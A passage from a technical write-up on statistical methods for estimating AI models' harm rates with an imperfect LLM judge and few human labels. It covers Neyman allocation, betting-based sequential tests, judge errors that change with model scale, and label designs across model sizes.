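The second term is large when the judge is badly wrong about outputs that people rarely label. To minimize the variance for a given number of labels, the team sets $\pi_i$ in proportion to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on output $i$. If there are only two groups and $g$ is the harm rate of an output's group, this rule gives the same 28–72 split as before. If every output has the same $\pi_i$, the method becomes prediction-powered inference.

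Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need. Their datasets come from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, so the same saving may not hold for harm labels. The method helps most when the judge is much more reliable on some outputs than on others and its probabilities show which ones.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also take the judge's price into account. For labels drawn at random, they calculate what share of the judged outputs people should label. In the 7.8% example, with group harm rates as the predictions, that share is about 13% at the TikTok crowd price and 2% at the doctors' price. By their formula, the team should ignore the judge and spend everything on people if the judge's mean squared error is larger than the variance of the human labels.

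### Labelling until the evidence is clear

Some teams need to make a decision rather than estimate a harm rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a limit, using an imperfect judge and some human labels. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best of several models by labelling the prompts on which the leading candidates' answers differ most. This method needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. But it picks prompts without randomness, so there are no selection probabilities to weight by, and harm rates estimated from the labels would be biased.

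A team that needs a decision can label one output at a time and stop when the answer is clear. It can't apply an ordinary test after every label, because repeated testing produces too many false positives. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a betting-based test called SOLD to decide whether a new version of a model is more accurate than the old one, less accurate, or about the same within a chosen tolerance.

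A betting test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a hypothesis before each label. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20. Each bet must be small enough that no label can make the wealth negative.

Neyman allocation is poorly suited to this last requirement. It rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, so the estimate gives each of those labels a large weight. If the judge were wrong on even one of them, the test could lose much of its wealth, so it has to keep every bet small. The wealth then grows slowly even if the judge is always right. Zhou and his coauthors give an example in which Neyman allocation labels a confident prompt about a sixth as often as an uncertain one, yet the confident prompt restricts the bets about eleven times as much.

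A more accurate judge can therefore increase the number of labels that Neyman allocation needs. In one simulation with 3,000 prompts, accuracy had improved by 7 percentage points and the tolerance was 5. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, the labels needed for Neyman allocation rose from 1,426 to 2,743. With the most accurate judge, SOLD needed 518. SOLD labels each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

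On updates of real models tested with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and random sampling with the judge's correction needed 1.4 times as many. On EVOUNA, where people had graded answers from question-answering systems, the other judge-assisted designs needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many labels as SOLD. These tests all measured accuracy, but the same procedure could test whether a larger model is more harmful than a smaller one. For a fixed budget such as the 700 labels, the betting constraint doesn't apply, and Neyman allocation is still the natural target.

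### When the judge's errors change with scale

A team can skip most of the human labels and fit the trend to the judge's verdicts if the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same for every model, although the slope will be too shallow. If these rates change with scale, the verdicts can show a trend that doesn't exist. Suppose the judge flags 2% of harmless outputs from every model, but its catch rate falls from 90% for the smallest model to 30% for the largest, perhaps because larger models phrase harmful answers more subtly.

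| Model code | Judge's catch rate | Flagged, if every harm rate is 8% | Flagged, if harm rises from 2% to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 90% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| −2 | 80% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| −1 | 70% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| 0 | 60% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Slope, points per step | | −0.80 | 0.36 |

In the third column, harm seems to fall by more than half, although it is constant. In the last column, most of the real trend disappears, and what remains bends downwards at the top. Judging more outputs would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

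The best evidence that judges behave like this comes from coding. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges assess code changes by 35 AI agents and compared their verdicts with the results of software tests. All three judges accepted changes that failed the tests more often when the agent was more capable, even on the same task. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed changes, depending on the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern on questions with known answers, where judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. Neither study measures harm, so the size and direction of the effect on a safety trend are unknown.

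#### Why each model needs its own labels

A common correction uses human labels to estimate the judge's two rates and then computes

$$\hat{h} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - a}{c - a}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula over raw verdicts. Estimating $c$ and $a$ on one model and reusing them for the rest could save many labels, but it makes the false trend steeper if the rates differ between models. In the example where every harm rate is 8%, reusing $c$ and $a$ from the smallest model changes the slope from −0.80 to −0.91, and reusing them from the largest changes it to −2.86.

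*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading this can be with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and shared correction rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, so separate labels don't fully correct for a very poor judge when the sample is small. Li found that reusing the correction rates from an agent's previous version raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

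Testing whether the judge's rates are constant is hard when harm is rare. To estimate a catch rate of 77% with a standard error of 10 points, a team needs about 18 harmful outputs. For a model with a harm rate of 2%, that means about 900 random labels, more than the whole budget in the running example. The team needs fewer labels if it labels some flagged and some unflagged outputs from every model and estimates each harm rate directly. The judge's errors then affect how precise each estimate is but don't bias it.

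Even then, the estimate is only as good as the human labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 of 1,050 responses as harmful, another marked 103, and the judge marked 163. Correcting the judge to match the second person would lower the measured rate of harmful responses by more than a third.

### Combining the judge with a design across models

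The choice of models and the choice of outputs are separate steps, so a team can combine any design across models with judge-guided selection:

1. Run the judge on every output from the models in the design.
2. Decide how many human labels each model gets.
3. Split each model's labels between flagged and unflagged outputs, and draw at random within each group.
4. Estimate each model's harm rate with weights from its own flagged share.
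5. Fit the trend to the estimated harm rates.

Suppose the judge catches 77% of harmful outputs and flags 4.3% of harmless ones for all seven models in the running example. With 700 labels and a straight trend, these are the standard errors of the slope, in percentage points per step:

| Design across models | Random outputs within each model | Judge-guided outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.33 |
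| 225 at each end, 50 elsewhere | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Extreme-point | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The even design with judge-guided selection is as precise as the extreme-point design without it. It also provides labels on all seven models, which the team can use to check for a curve or a jump in the trend.

The judge reduces only the labelling noise, so differences between models of similar size account for a larger share of the remaining error. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, judge-guided selection lowers the slope's standard error from 0.58 to 0.52 under the extreme-point design and from 0.63 to 0.50 under the even design. With the judge, the even design is therefore slightly better, even when the trend is straight.

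These figures assume that the judge works equally well at every scale. If its catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, as in the earlier example, each chosen label would be worth 5 random ones for the smallest model but only 1.2 for the largest. A small random pilot on each model would give a first idea of where the judge is weak. The team could then label more outputs from the models where the judge saves the fewest labels.

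Judge-guided selection also loses some of the benefit of using the same prompts for every model, because the judge flags different prompts for different models. Labelling the same prompts for every model avoids this, but a judge helps less with paired comparisons than with single rates. For web agents with expert labels, Li estimates that a judge could make each label as informative as 1.64 labels for one agent's success rate, but only 1.30 for the difference between two agents on the same tasks. In his coding data, the judge narrowed the interval for such a difference by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks.
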